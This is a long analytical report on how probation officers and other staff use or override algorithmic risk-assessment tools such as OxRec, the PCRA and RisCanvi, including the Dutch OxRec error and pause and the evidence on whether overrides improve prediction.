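The inspectors also interviewed five officers. Some gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and said that it meant they had to think and explain less. In doubtful cases it was sometimes decisive. Others said that they still had to justify their conclusions in full and could depart from the tool. The interviews establish that some officers rely on the score, but five are too few to show how common this is.

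A 2021 study from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which the Inspectorate cites, found that the OxRec score and criminal history had the most influence on officers' final judgment of general risk, and that OxRec had the most influence on their judgment of violence risk. The researchers did not consider the tool decisive. One would also expect this result if officers and OxRec were responding to the same facts, since a long record of violence should raise both the OxRec score and the officer's own estimate of risk.

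The services are more confident in their Algorithm Register entry, where they write that "there is always meaningful human intervention" when officers use OxRec. They mention consultation with colleagues and cite research showing that officers work as intended. An officer did make the final choice in every case, so the statement is true in the sense that Virginia's law would require, but it gives little indication of whether the officer would have noticed a wrong score.

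### Why nobody can tell whether the advice changed

The Dutch government has accepted the Inspectorate's estimate of the errors but says it cannot determine their consequences. In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the state secretary explained that advice always rests on a human judgment that nobody can reconstruct afterward. According to the letter, nobody can therefore know whether officers would have given different advice with a correct score, let alone whether a court would have decided differently.

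The services' records don't show whether a score changed an officer's mind. Suppose an officer thought a man leaving prison was high risk, saw OxRec's "medium" and wrote "medium" in her report. Her file would look the same as that of a colleague who had thought "medium" all along. If the software had saved each officer's first view, the services could now find the cases in which an officer moved toward a wrong score. The officers' involvement was supposed to protect people from the tool's mistakes, but it has made the damage impossible to measure, which fits Green's worry about human oversight.

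The services could still learn something about the consequences. The inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, and courts publish only some of their judgments. Someone could recompute the scores in those cases and see which people would have had a different risk level. That wouldn't prove that any sentence was wrong, but it would show courts and defense lawyers which cases to review.

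### The pause

The inspectors told the services' directors about their first findings in July 2025. The services repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the report came out. State secretary Van Bruggen acknowledged in a written exchange with parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), that the ministry had also known since mid-2025. Asked why the services had not paused the tool sooner, Van Bruggen answered that a pause affects the daily work of many officers and that the services needed time to agree on new procedures.

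At the usual rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 assessments in those seven months, some of them after the repair. The services had warned the Inspectorate that stopping use of the tool would seriously harm their operations. That may be true, but they could have kept using it and still told officers in July that the scores were wrong, and in which direction.

While OxRec is paused, officers still assess the risk of reoffending with the structured questionnaire, and the sex-offense tools remain in use. According to the ministry, review by a second person or discussion with colleagues replaces the OxRec score as a check on quality. A colleague can question a weak argument or point out a missing fact, which OxRec could not do. But colleagues in the same office have had the same training and may miss the same things, and the ministry offered no evidence on whether this check works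 better or worse than the tool did.

The services intend to bring OxRec back. They have promised to check all of the software first, to examine whether the tool discriminates, and to draw up a protocol for evaluating it. By February 16, 2026, the Algorithm Register listed OxRec as "in development", and the services were repeating the Dutch validation. Van Bruggen expected to report to parliament in autumn 2026 on their progress. It is unclear whether OxRec has since returned to use.

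The pause gives the Dutch probation services a chance to test their officers' unaided judgment. Since February, officers have been recording judgments of risk without first seeing an OxRec score, which they had not done routinely since 2018. The services could calculate a corrected score for the same people, keep it from the officers, and compare both the scores and the judgments with who reoffends over the next two years. That would show whether officers really predict reoffending no better than chance.

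## Whether officers defer to the tool, and whether requiring written reasons helps

In the Netherlands, officers' final judgments matched OxRec's risk level in 78 percent of cases, but nobody can tell how often officers changed their minds to match the tool. Suppose two agencies each handle 1,000 cases with that same agreement rate. Officers' own views differ from the score in 300 cases at Agency A and 600 at Agency B.

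| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the officer first disagrees | 300 | 600 |
| Cases in which she then moves to the tool's answer | 80 | 380 |
| Disagreements that remain | 220 | 220 |
| Agreement rate | 78% | 78% |
| Switching rate | 27% | 63% |

The table assumes that no officer who agreed with the score at first later moved away from it. Seeing the score changes the result in 8 percent of cases at Agency A and 38 percent at Agency B, but a manager who sees only the final levels can't tell the agencies apart. Managers can see the difference only if officers record a judgment before they see the score.

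Agency B's officers may be right to move so often. Suppose auditors review the 600 disagreements and find that the score was sound in 400 and rested on a mistake in 200. If the officers' 380 moves included 340 of the sound cases and 40 of the mistaken ones, they would be using the tool well. If they included 253 and 127, about 63 percent of each group, the officers would be following the tool whether or not it was right.

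*Training to See Risk*, by Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues, describes four training meetings in 2010 and 2011 at which large numbers of US federal officers watched a 24-minute mock interview with a man in his fifties who had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges. They also read his presentence report, then used their own judgment to choose one of four risk levels. The next day, after learning the PCRA's scoring rules, they used it to rate the same man. His correct score was 6, or low/moderate.

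On the first day, without the PCRA, 30 percent of 1,087 officers rated the man low/moderate, half rated him moderate, and 17 percent rated him high. On the second day, using the PCRA, 91 percent of 1,049 officers arrived at low/moderate. Seven in ten officers had initially chosen a different level from the tool's, which would not be visible from the PCRA results alone. These figures don't measure how often officers switched to the tool's rating when they disagreed with it, because the trainers told them on the second day to score the man, not to decide whether they agreed with the score. The trainers also hadn't defined the four levels, so some of the first-day disagreement may have been about what "moderate" means.

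### Officers who complete the tool and decide some other way

Viglione, Rudes and Taxman found that officers in two adult probation settings routinely scored people but rarely linked the scores to their decisions. The officers discussed risk and needs indirectly, in conversations of either 20 to 45 minutes or 3 to 10 minutes, according to *Danielle Rudes*, a research summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. They also administered the tool in different ways and weren't interested in its background.

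Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, used a national survey to study frontline community corrections staff whose agencies required them to complete a tool and base decisions on it, and grouped those who gave similar answers. About half completed the tools carefully and honestly and tended to use the results. The others completed the tools but often made decisions that didn't match the results, and some manipulated the information they entered. Such manipulation raises the rate at which an agency's decisions match the tool's results, even though the officers aren't deferring to the tool.

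Australian officers report similar habits. In *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, Schaefer and Williamson (2018) emailed a survey to 125 probation and parole staff, and 75 replied, according to Colorado Probation's summary of the study. About a third of respondents had completed assessments carelessly, and a quarter had minimized, exaggerated or manipulated information. More than half had made decisions stricter or more lenient than the tool recommended.

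A quarter of 75 is only about 19 people, and staff who agree to answer questions about compliance may not be typical. Some of what the survey counted as noncompliance may also have been good practice. For example, 78 percent said they frequently worked on needs the tool hadn't identified, which would include helping someone with a gambling problem, because gambling isn't among the PCRA's 15 items. It is more worrying that emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times as likely not to use the tools properly. This suggests that an agency should be careful about adding paperwork to protect officers' judgment.

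People may also ignore a tool because it gives them nothing to use. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and eight other officials about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, including strong supporters of risk assessment. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed so much from the tool that judges saw only "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt the judge to order a fuller report. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached took part, but her study suggests that not every departure from a tool is a considered disagreement.

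### Catalonia, where staff almost always agree

Catalonia, Spain, uses a tool called RisCanvi to inform decisions about prison furloughs, transfers and parole. Staff interview each person about every six months and rate up to 43 items. The software then gives a risk level for each of five outcomes, including violent reoffending and self-harm. About 100 staff members called validators check whether the level fits what their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Catalan official Jordi Camps said the tool's result matches the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more". *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 report that put the disagreement rate at 3.2 percent.

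Agudo and colleagues think these figures suggest excessive compliance, since only 18 percent of the people RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend. That isn't a strong argument, because a high rating can be reasonable even if most people who receive it never reoffend, as long as their risk is well above average. Violent reoffending is rare. In Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit of the algorithm, about 7 percent of a sample released in 2015 had returned to prison over a violent crime by 2020. A validator looking at 100 high-risk files cannot reliably pick out the 18 people who will reoffend.

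A better reason for concern is that validators change too few results to make up for much weakness in the tool. In the same audit, about 30 percent of the sample committed some kind of new offense, and the full version of RisCanvi had rated 81 percent of those reoffenders low or medium, or roughly 24 of every 100 people in the sample. If validators change five results in 100, they can raise the rating of at most five of those 24. A medium rating for someone who later reoffends isn't necessarily a mistake, however, and the figures come from different years.

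Even agreement above 95 percent doesn't prove that staff defer to the tool. In focus groups reported in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), some professionals who work with RisCanvi said they "compensate" for a high rating on one item with lower ratings on others, so that the final score matches what they think is right for the person. This produces agreement without deference. Other staff may not understand how RisCanvi reaches its final assessment of a person's risk. Euronews (2024) reported on an audit that found confusion about this in interviews with frontline staff.

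Catalonia can't separate these explanations with the data it collects. Agudo and colleagues describe software that shows its assessment first and offers buttons to confirm or modify it. Staff never enter their own judgment beforehand, so nobody can calculate a switching rate.

### What child-welfare screeners did with wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. Call screeners there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will be placed in care outside the home or reported again. If the score for removal from home is 18 or more, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

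For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

The screeners were using the tool. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, but among reports that should have scored 18 or more for removal, it rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent. They also used their own judgment. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the screeners'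 extra concern seems justified.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top band, the researchers found no clear sign that screeners corrected for them. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close, and 57 percent of those where the tool had triggered that requirement by mistake, although some of those reports may have deserved investigation for other reasons. A frightening phone call can alert a screener that a score is too low, but an ordinary call may contain nothing to show that a score is too high. If probation officers have the same difficulty, people like Paul are more likely to stay under unnecessary supervision than to get too little.

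But the pattern may differ between jobs. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations with calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, and were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent crimes.

The screeners in the Allegheny study recorded no judgment before seeing the score, so the study cannot show whether they noticed that the score was wrong or made up their minds from the call and hardly considered it. Many of the scoring errors were also small. The screeners were well placed to catch mistakes, because they could open the records behind the score and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

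Paul's officer would have a harder task than the screeners in Allegheny, because the clerk's mistake is in the file itself. In Allegheny the tool misread accurate records, so a screener could find the correct information by opening the file.

### Evidence from the courts

Researchers have studied judges more than probation officers. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (March 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. They found that judges often override the tools, and they found no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's recommendations lost influence over time, whereas one would expect their influence to grow if judges were becoming used to deferring to the tool.

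The best evidence in the review comes from a field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, in 1,891 cases. Researchers randomly assigned whether the judge would receive the tool's recommendation in each case. Judges who received it followed it 70 percent of the time, but their decisions were wrong about reoffending as often as those of judges who hadn't received it. The cases without a recommendation show what judges do without the tool, which the agreement rate alone can't show.

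These findings shouldn't be applied directly to probation, because a judge hears arguments from two sides in open court, while an officer may work alone with a supervisor who watches her override rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also note that the good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. Still, their review is evidence against assuming that anyone who sees a score will follow it. Catalonia's figure is 3 percent, while in the surveys half the staff follow their own judgment, so an agency can't guess its officers' switching rate from research done elsewhere.

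### When only disagreement needs a reason

The usual override rule makes it easier to agree with the tool than to override it. An officer can accept the score with one click, but to reject it she has to write an explanation, wait for a supervisor and put her name to a forecast that may turn out badly. If she has 15 minutes for an assessment and the explanation takes ten, she has a strong incentive to accept a score she doubts.

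Requiring written reasons discourages weak overrides, which people who favor the score as the default may see as an advantage. But it also discourages well-founded ones when the officer is busy, and a determined officer with a poor reason will still write it down. Whether an officer overrides the score therefore depends partly on their time and determination.

Fear of blame adds to the imbalance. Oleson and colleagues point out that officers can face serious consequences for underrating the risk of someone who goes on to commit a serious crime, but few for overrating the risk of someone harmless. An officer who lowers a high score takes a personal risk that she would avoid by accepting it. *The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement*, a study of RisCanvi and another Spanish tool, argues that this defensive pressure and automation bias lead professionals to set aside their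 own views. The study relies on legal and institutional documents, so it can't show how often this happens.

The extra effort doesn't always stop people from overriding the tool. In Allegheny, screeners closed about a third of the reports that the tool had flagged for investigation, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval.

Supporters of written reasons hope that having to explain a decision makes people think harder. The experimental evidence concerns accountability more generally. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2000 work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which social accountability reduced automation bias. This is encouraging, but expecting to answer for a decision isn't the same as filling in a box on a form. The research also concerns automated cockpits, where a pilot can check an instrument against the facts, whereas an officer can't check in advance whether someone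 will reoffend.

Whether officers defer to the tool also depends on what they are accountable for. Miller and Maloney found that monitoring by the agency may be one reason some staff comply with tools more than others. If supervisors question only overrides, they hold officers accountable for agreeing with the tool. To hold officers accountable for accuracy, supervisors would also have to question some decisions that agree with the tool.

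Kentucky requires judges to explain departures from a pretrial tool's recommendations. Pruss, citing a study by Alex Albright, reports that judges rejected lenient recommendations, more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so the tool didn't increase the number of people released. De-Arteaga and colleagues report from the same study that judges in counties with a larger white population followed the tool more. The requirement to give reasons didn't make departures rare or even-handed. It may have prevented some, but finding out would require comparing these judges with others who had the same tool and didn't have to give reasons.

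Officers can also write reasons without thinking much about them. California's parole agents chose factors to fit a sanction they already had in mind, and federal officers often cited facts already included in the score. Researchers know about the federal problem because those officers had to write down their reasons. So far, there is better evidence that written reasons help other people find mistakes than that they help officers avoid making them.

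### Does judging first protect the officer?

Agudo and colleagues tested the effect of making a judgment before seeing an AI's answer. They asked 150 members of the public in Spain to decide three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system also estimated the defendant's guilt, correctly in two cases and wrongly in the third. Half of the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's estimate. The others saw the estimate first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their judgment.

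In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66 percent of people who judged before seeing its answer were right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw it first. But after the people who had judged first saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change their own, only 43 percent were right. At the same step, 34 percent of those who had seen the AI's answer first were right, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. People who judged first did worse in the two cases where the AI was right. Before seeing its answer, 35 percent judged both cases correctly, compared with 63 percent of those who saw it first.

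Other experiments give more support to judging before seeing the algorithm's output. In one that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicting pretrial misconduct were most accurate when they made a forecast both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In another, about the ingredients of meals, people who judged first were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Portela and colleagues came closest to the work of a probation officer. Participants predicted violent reoffending in 11 cases, saw the forecast of an improved version of RisCanvi, and could then revise their own. The 29 specialists in criminology and related fields, most of them working professionals, revised 37 percent of their predictions. Students and practitioners of data science revised only 13 percent. In these two groups together, the average AUC rose by 0.05 to 0.08 after revision, so the changes mostly helped. (The 37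 percent is a share of all predictions, including those already close to the tool's, so it isn't a switching rate.)

The experiment also suggests that people's first judgments can become less useful when they expect to see an algorithm's forecast. In one round with members of the public, people who knew they would see the forecast made less accurate first predictions (AUC 0.58) than people who would never see one (AUC 0.65). Portela and colleagues think the first group may have made less effort. The group without the algorithm had only 17 people, so this is weak evidence. Participants' first predictions also moved closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the cases. After a year of using a tool, an officer's first judgment might be mostly a guess at the tool's forecast.

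### A record that asks for a reason either way

An agency could make both choices equally demanding with a short record for each assessment:

1. After the interview, and before scoring any items, the officer enters the level she thinks is right and the two or three facts that matter most. The form defines each level, so that "moderate" means the same to her as it does on the tool. The software then locks the entry.
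2. She scores the items, and the software shows the total, the level and the answers behind them. It keeps a log of any answers she changes after seeing the total.
3. She enters her final level.
4. She gives a reason in one or two sentences, whether or not she agrees with the score.

The order matters for a tool like the PCRA because the points are public. An officer who has scored 15 items can add them up in her head, so hiding the total would achieve little.

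For Paul, with the misfiled arrest in his record, the reason would depend on what his officer decided:

| First judgment | Score | Final level | What the officer has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low/moderate | Moderate | Moderate | What she learned from the score that changed her mind |
| Low/moderate | Moderate | Low/moderate | What the score leaves out or gets wrong |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Which facts support the level |

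In the first row, the officer would have to look for whatever raised the score. She would find eight arrests, though Paul had told her about seven, and might ask him about the eighth. Under an ordinary override rule, she could have accepted "moderate" without looking. The record gives less protection in the third row, because her judgment and the tool's score may both be based on the same false arrest.

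Supervisors would review a random sample of the records, including those where everyone agreed. In a small random share of cases, the agency could also hide the score until after the final decision, to see what officers decide without the tool. Officers wouldn't know in advance which cases these were, so they would have a reason to take the first judgment seriously.

If the record added three minutes to each assessment, the Dutch services, which complete 43,500 a year, would need about 2,200 more hours of work annually. Officers may also start to write stock phrases such as "score consistent with interview". Supervisors can reject these, but they would have to read the records to find them.

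Researchers have tested parts of this design. Several experiments support judging first, though the results described above are mixed, and more than a thousand officers did it without difficulty in the federal training exercise. Making people accountable has reduced automation bias in cockpit research. But none of these experiments compared people who had to explain agreement with people who didn't, or tested the whole record in a working probation office.

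### A trial that could settle it

A trial could assign probation officers at random to four versions of the form.

| | Reason needed only for departures | Reason needed either way |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer sees the score first** | The usual override rule | Tests the effect of explaining agreement |
| **Officer judges first** | Tests the effect of judging first | The full record |

Each officer would assess 40 closed files, four of which contain a planted mistake that makes the score wrong. Using closed files puts no one at risk, and researchers already know who reoffended. If officers who see the score first accept 60 percent of the wrong scores, and officers who judge first accept 45 percent, the study would need about 170 decisions on wrong scores from each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. One officer's four decisions will tend to resemble each other,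 so the study would realistically need about 140 officers in total, which a large state agency could manage. Half of each group would have to explain their decision whenever they agree with the score, so the study could also test the effect of that requirement with the same officers.

The researchers should count how often officers reject correct scores as well as how often they accept wrong ones. If judging a case before seeing the score makes officers reject both kinds more often, it has only made them more stubborn. The experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests that people can lose the benefit of good advice. The researchers should also measure how long each step takes. If explaining why they agree with a score takes officers several minutes and catches no more mistakes, an agency could drop that step. It could keep the first judgment, which takes a few seconds to enter and is needed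 to calculate the switching rate.

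## Whether overrides predict reoffending better than the score

An officer can give a good reason for overriding the tool's risk level and still be wrong about the person. Researchers can check by comparing how well the officers' final levels and the tool's original levels predicted who was later arrested. In almost every study so far, the officers' levels predicted arrests no better than the tool's. It is hard to say how much this counts against officers' judgment, because an override also changes how closely an officer watches the person, and some overrides were not meant to predict reoffending.

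### The federal overrides

In one of the largest studies (Cohen and colleagues, 2020), federal officers overrode the PCRA for 27,480 of 259,571 people, or 10.6 percent, and raised the risk level in about 99 percent of those cases. The researchers counted new arrests over the next two years and ranked the same people twice, once by the tool's level and once by the officer's final level.

| Type of override | People | Arrested within two years | AUC of the tool's level | AUC of the final level |
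|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offense policy | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The ranking got worse after every type of override. Among people with discretionary overrides, those the PCRA had rated low risk had a 7 percent arrest rate, and those it had rated moderate had a 29 percent rate. After the overrides, the officers' top two levels, moderate and high, had similar rates of 18 and 22 percent.

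The fall to 0.51 for sex-offense overrides was nearly inevitable under the policy. Officers put 93 percent of these people at the high level, and a ranking that gives everyone the same rank has an AUC of 0.5, however dangerous they are. The figure shows that the policy ignored real differences within the group, but not whether the group as a whole belonged at the high level. That would require a comparison with people whose own scores placed them at that level.

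The 2016 article by Cohen and colleagues makes that comparison. Its 58,524 people come from the early part of the period that the 2020 study covers, so it examines some of the same cases more closely but doesn't independently confirm the result. People who scored high had a 32 percent chance of arrest within a year. For people whom officers had raised to high, the chance was 4 percent if they had scored low, 11 percent if low/moderate and 21 percent if moderate. Across the whole sample, including people whose levels officers left unchanged, the AUC calculated from the published counts was about 0.70 for the tool's levels and 0.67 for the final levels. Overrides therefore made the rankings slightly less accurate, even though officers changed fewer than 10 percent of the levels.

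### The reasons officers gave

For the 2020 study, Cohen and colleagues coded the written reasons for 11,502 of the 13,228 discretionary overrides. An officer could give more than one reason for an override.

| Reason | Share of coded overrides | Does the PCRA already score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% | Yes |
| Mental health | 14.2% | No, but severe mental illness is a policy ground |
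| Noncompliance | 12.4% | Yes, among its criminal history items |
| Violent history or propensity | 12.4% | Partly, and persistent violence is a policy ground |
| History of sex offending | 9.8% | No, but a sex offense conviction is a policy ground |
| Criminal history | 9.6% | Yes |
| New to supervision | 9.5% | No |
| Location monitoring | 8.9% | No |

Double-counting a fact such as addiction would be justified if the PCRA gave it too few points. This is easy to test for addiction. If the PCRA gives it too few points, people whom officers moved to a higher risk level for substance abuse should have more arrests than people with the same score whom officers left alone. The article doesn't break down arrests by the reason for the override, so it groups overrides for addiction with those for credible threats. The federal courts already have the data for this analysis, and supervisors could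 use the results to decide which reasons to accept.

Being new to supervision is a weak reason for an override, since many people in the study who got no override were also new. About 36 percent of discretionary overrides belonged under one of the policy categories, and the 2016 study also found many that did. Officers could have ticked a box for these, but some wrote long accounts of the person's mental health instead. Cohen and colleagues suspect that ticking a box made officers feel that the form was replacing their judgment.

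Many agencies rely most on one safeguard, which is to require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override. Every discretionary override in this study had both, yet the final levels predicted arrests less well than the PCRA's. These requirements therefore don't guarantee that overrides will improve on the score. They may still have prevented worse overrides, but this is unclear because the study has no comparison group of officers who could override without explaining, and it doesn't count the requests that supervisors refused.

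Discretionary overrides harmed prediction less than sex-offense overrides did, but the requirement to give a written reason may not explain the difference. Officers using discretion usually moved people up by a single level, while the sex-offense policy moved most low-risk people up by three, and smaller moves disturb a ranking less whether or not anyone has to explain them.

### Did closer supervision prevent the arrests?

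Someone defending the officers could say that they were right about the danger and then averted it. If an officer correctly judges that a man scored low/moderate is likely to reoffend, raises his risk level to high, and keeps him from reoffending by visiting every week, his clean record will make her override look like a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues considered this objection and rejected it because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. This reply doesn't work. Both rates count the same arrests among the same 27,480 people, and moving people between levels can't change the total. The two rates would therefore be equal no matter how many crimes supervision had prevented.

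The 2016 article has better evidence. It reports how often officers were in contact with each person or with people who knew them, such as employers and relatives.

| Tool's level | Contacts a month, level unchanged | Contacts a month, raised to high | Arrested within a year, level unchanged | Arrested within a year, raised to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.9% | 10.8% |
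| Moderate | 2.5 | 3.7 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 3.3 | – | 32.0% | – |

The officers did supervise people more closely after raising their risk level. But people who had scored high were getting the same number of contacts, and 32 percent of them had a new arrest. If the low scorers whom officers raised to high had been equally risky, about 32 percent of them should also have had a new arrest under similar supervision, but only 4.2 percent did. To explain that gap, supervision would have to work far better on people with overrides than on anyone else. It might work a little better, because the low-risk people with overrides who received contract treatment got about four hours of it a month, compared with about two for high scorers. But the extra treatment is unlikely to account for a difference of 28 points.

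The comparison across each row is less conclusive. People raised to high had almost exactly the same arrest rate as people with the same original level whose level officers didn't change, even though those raised had far more contact with officers. The officers' concerns may have added no predictive information to the score, and the extra contact may have made no difference. Or the people they raised may have been somewhat riskier, and the extra contact may have reduced their arrests enough to offset this. The second explanation requires the two effects to cancel out at all three levels, which would be quite a coincidence, but the figures don't rule it out.

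Close supervision can affect the arrest figures in other ways. An officer who sees someone three times a month has more chances to notice a crime and call the police, which makes overrides look more accurate than they were. She also has more chances to notice a missed drug test. The researchers excluded arrests for technical violations, so a person who went back to prison over missed tests in month three would have had little opportunity for a new arrest during the rest of the follow-up. This makes overrides look less accurate than they were.

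### What the odds ratio of 0.43 compares

Cohen and colleagues also matched 25,180 people who had overrides with people who had none but lived in the same federal district and were similar in PCRA score, age, sex and race. They reported an odds ratio of 0.43, meaning that the odds of arrest (the chance of arrest divided by the chance of no arrest) were 57 percent lower for people with overrides. They present this as evidence that people with overrides were much less likely to be arrested than similar people without them.

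This result arises because the regression also adjusts for supervision level, not because officers were good at picking out unusually safe people and raising their level. The level it adjusts for must be the one after the override, because the coefficients imply an arrest rate of about 8 percent for people with overrides at the low/moderate level. That is close to the 7.5 percent rate of people whom officers had moved to that level, and far from the 18.7 percent rate of people whom the PCRA had put there.

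The regression's adjustment for risk level undoes the matching. Suppose Paul and another man both score 9, both have a 19 percent chance of arrest over two years, and an officer raises only Paul to high. The matching correctly pairs the two men, but the regression then compares Paul with people at the high level who have no override, and their chance of arrest is about 39 percent. The odds ratio for the override is therefore 0.37, even though the override added no information about Paul's chance of arrest and did not change it.

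The 0.43 therefore means that people whom officers moved up to a level had fewer arrests than people whose scores put them there, as the 2016 article had already found. To learn whether officers spotted extra risk, the researchers would have to compare the matched groups without adjusting for the final level. A rough estimate from the published coefficients is that 13 to 15 percent of the matched people without overrides were arrested within two years, assuming that the PCRA had spread them across its levels much as it had the people with overrides. The rate for people with overrides was about 15 percent. The officers seem to have chosen people who were about as likely to be arrested as their scores suggested, or slightly more likely.

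### The few overrides that lowered the level

Federal officers lowered the level in only about 250 cases. These cases get little attention in either article, but they may be the best sign that officers sometimes know something that the score doesn't reflect.

In the 2020 study, officers moved 175 people down to the low level, and 9.7 percent of them (about 17) were arrested within two years. Most of the 175 had scored low/moderate. Among all people with discretionary overrides who had started at low/moderate, 20.6 percent were arrested. At that rate, about 36 of the 175 would have been arrested, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

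Closer supervision can't explain this result, because the override would normally have reduced the number of contacts. Some of these people may have scored 6, the bottom of the low/moderate band, where the risk is lower than the band's average. An analysis by exact score would show how much of the difference this explains. Until someone does one, the thousands of upward overrides aren't enough to conclude that officers can't recognize a wrong score. Officers may be better at recognizing when a score is too high, even though they have more reason to act when they fear it is too low.

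### Other tools and other places

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analyzed people with overrides separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. The review concluded that overrides are common, don't improve prediction, and in many cases seem to harm it.

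Much of the research on adults comes from Canada and concerns the Level of Service family of tools, which San Luis Obispo County also uses. It includes *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) and a 2015 follow-up by the same team; *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018); and *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021).

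*Predictive validity of the youth level of service/case management inventory* (Schmidt, Sinclair and Thomasdóttir, 2016) and *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) examine the version for young people. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) examines Ohio's own tool. Some of the older figures in the table come from the literature review in the 2020 federal study.

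| Study | People | Overrides | Accuracy of the final levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2016 | 58,524 on US federal supervision | 9.4%, of which 98% upward | Arrest rates after upward overrides matched the original level |
| Wormith and colleagues, 2012 | 24,245 Canadians convicted of general crimes and 1,905 of sex crimes | 15.1% and 35.1%, mostly upward | Lower on every measure of reoffending |
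| Wormith and colleagues, 2015 | 24,758 non-Aboriginal and 1,692 Aboriginal Canadians | In both groups | Significantly lower in both groups, for general and violent reoffending |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2016 | 204 Canadian youths with sexual offenses and 185 with other offenses | 74% and 41.6%, all upward | Lower for violent, nonviolent and sexual reoffending |
| McCafferty, 2017 | 11,008 Ohio youths | 7%, varying by county | Lower, but not significantly |
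| Guay and Parent, 2018 | 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody | 6.5%, of which 61% downward | Lower among the 237 people with overrides |
| Orton and colleagues, 2021 | 40,539 people in Ontario | 15.4%, of which 94% upward | Generally lower |
| Quebec youth study | 597 youths in one metropolitan region | 32.5%, of which 93% upward | No improvement |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2024 | 1,259 youths | 10.8% | No better than chance among those with overrides |

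No study in the table found that overrides made the levels more accurate overall. This agreement is impressive because the studies cover both adults and young people and very different override rates. It is somewhat less impressive than nine rows suggest, since Wormith's two samples are almost the same size and probably contain many of the same people. More importantly, all nine studies followed people whose supervision the override may have changed. If closer supervision prevented some of the reoffending that officers expected, every study would understate how well officers predicted it, and so would a tenth study of the same kind.

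Unlike the other studies, Guay and Parent's study had more downward overrides (144) than upward ones (93). If overrides reduce accuracy only because anxious officers raise people's risk levels, accuracy should not have fallen in this sample. It did fall, which is evidence against the hopeful reading of the 175 federal cases. But only 237 people had overrides, and the published comparison combines both directions.

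The drop to chance-level prediction in the 2024 youth study is also less alarming than it sounds. Officers overrode the scores of only about 136 young people (10.8 percent). They were especially likely to override scores near the top of the moderate band, and any ranking of people with similar scores will be poor. Those officers may have been reacting to the same problem as Paul's officer, who has to treat 9 points and 10 points as different levels.

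Several of the researchers had a stake in the tools. Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, and four of the researchers on the 2016 and 2020 federal studies worked for the office that runs the PCRA. This is a reason for outsiders to repeat the work, although the developers themselves built overrides into their tools. They have suggested override rates of no more than 10 percent, and perhaps no more than 2 or 3 percent. Cohen and colleagues found no research establishing the best rate and called for some.

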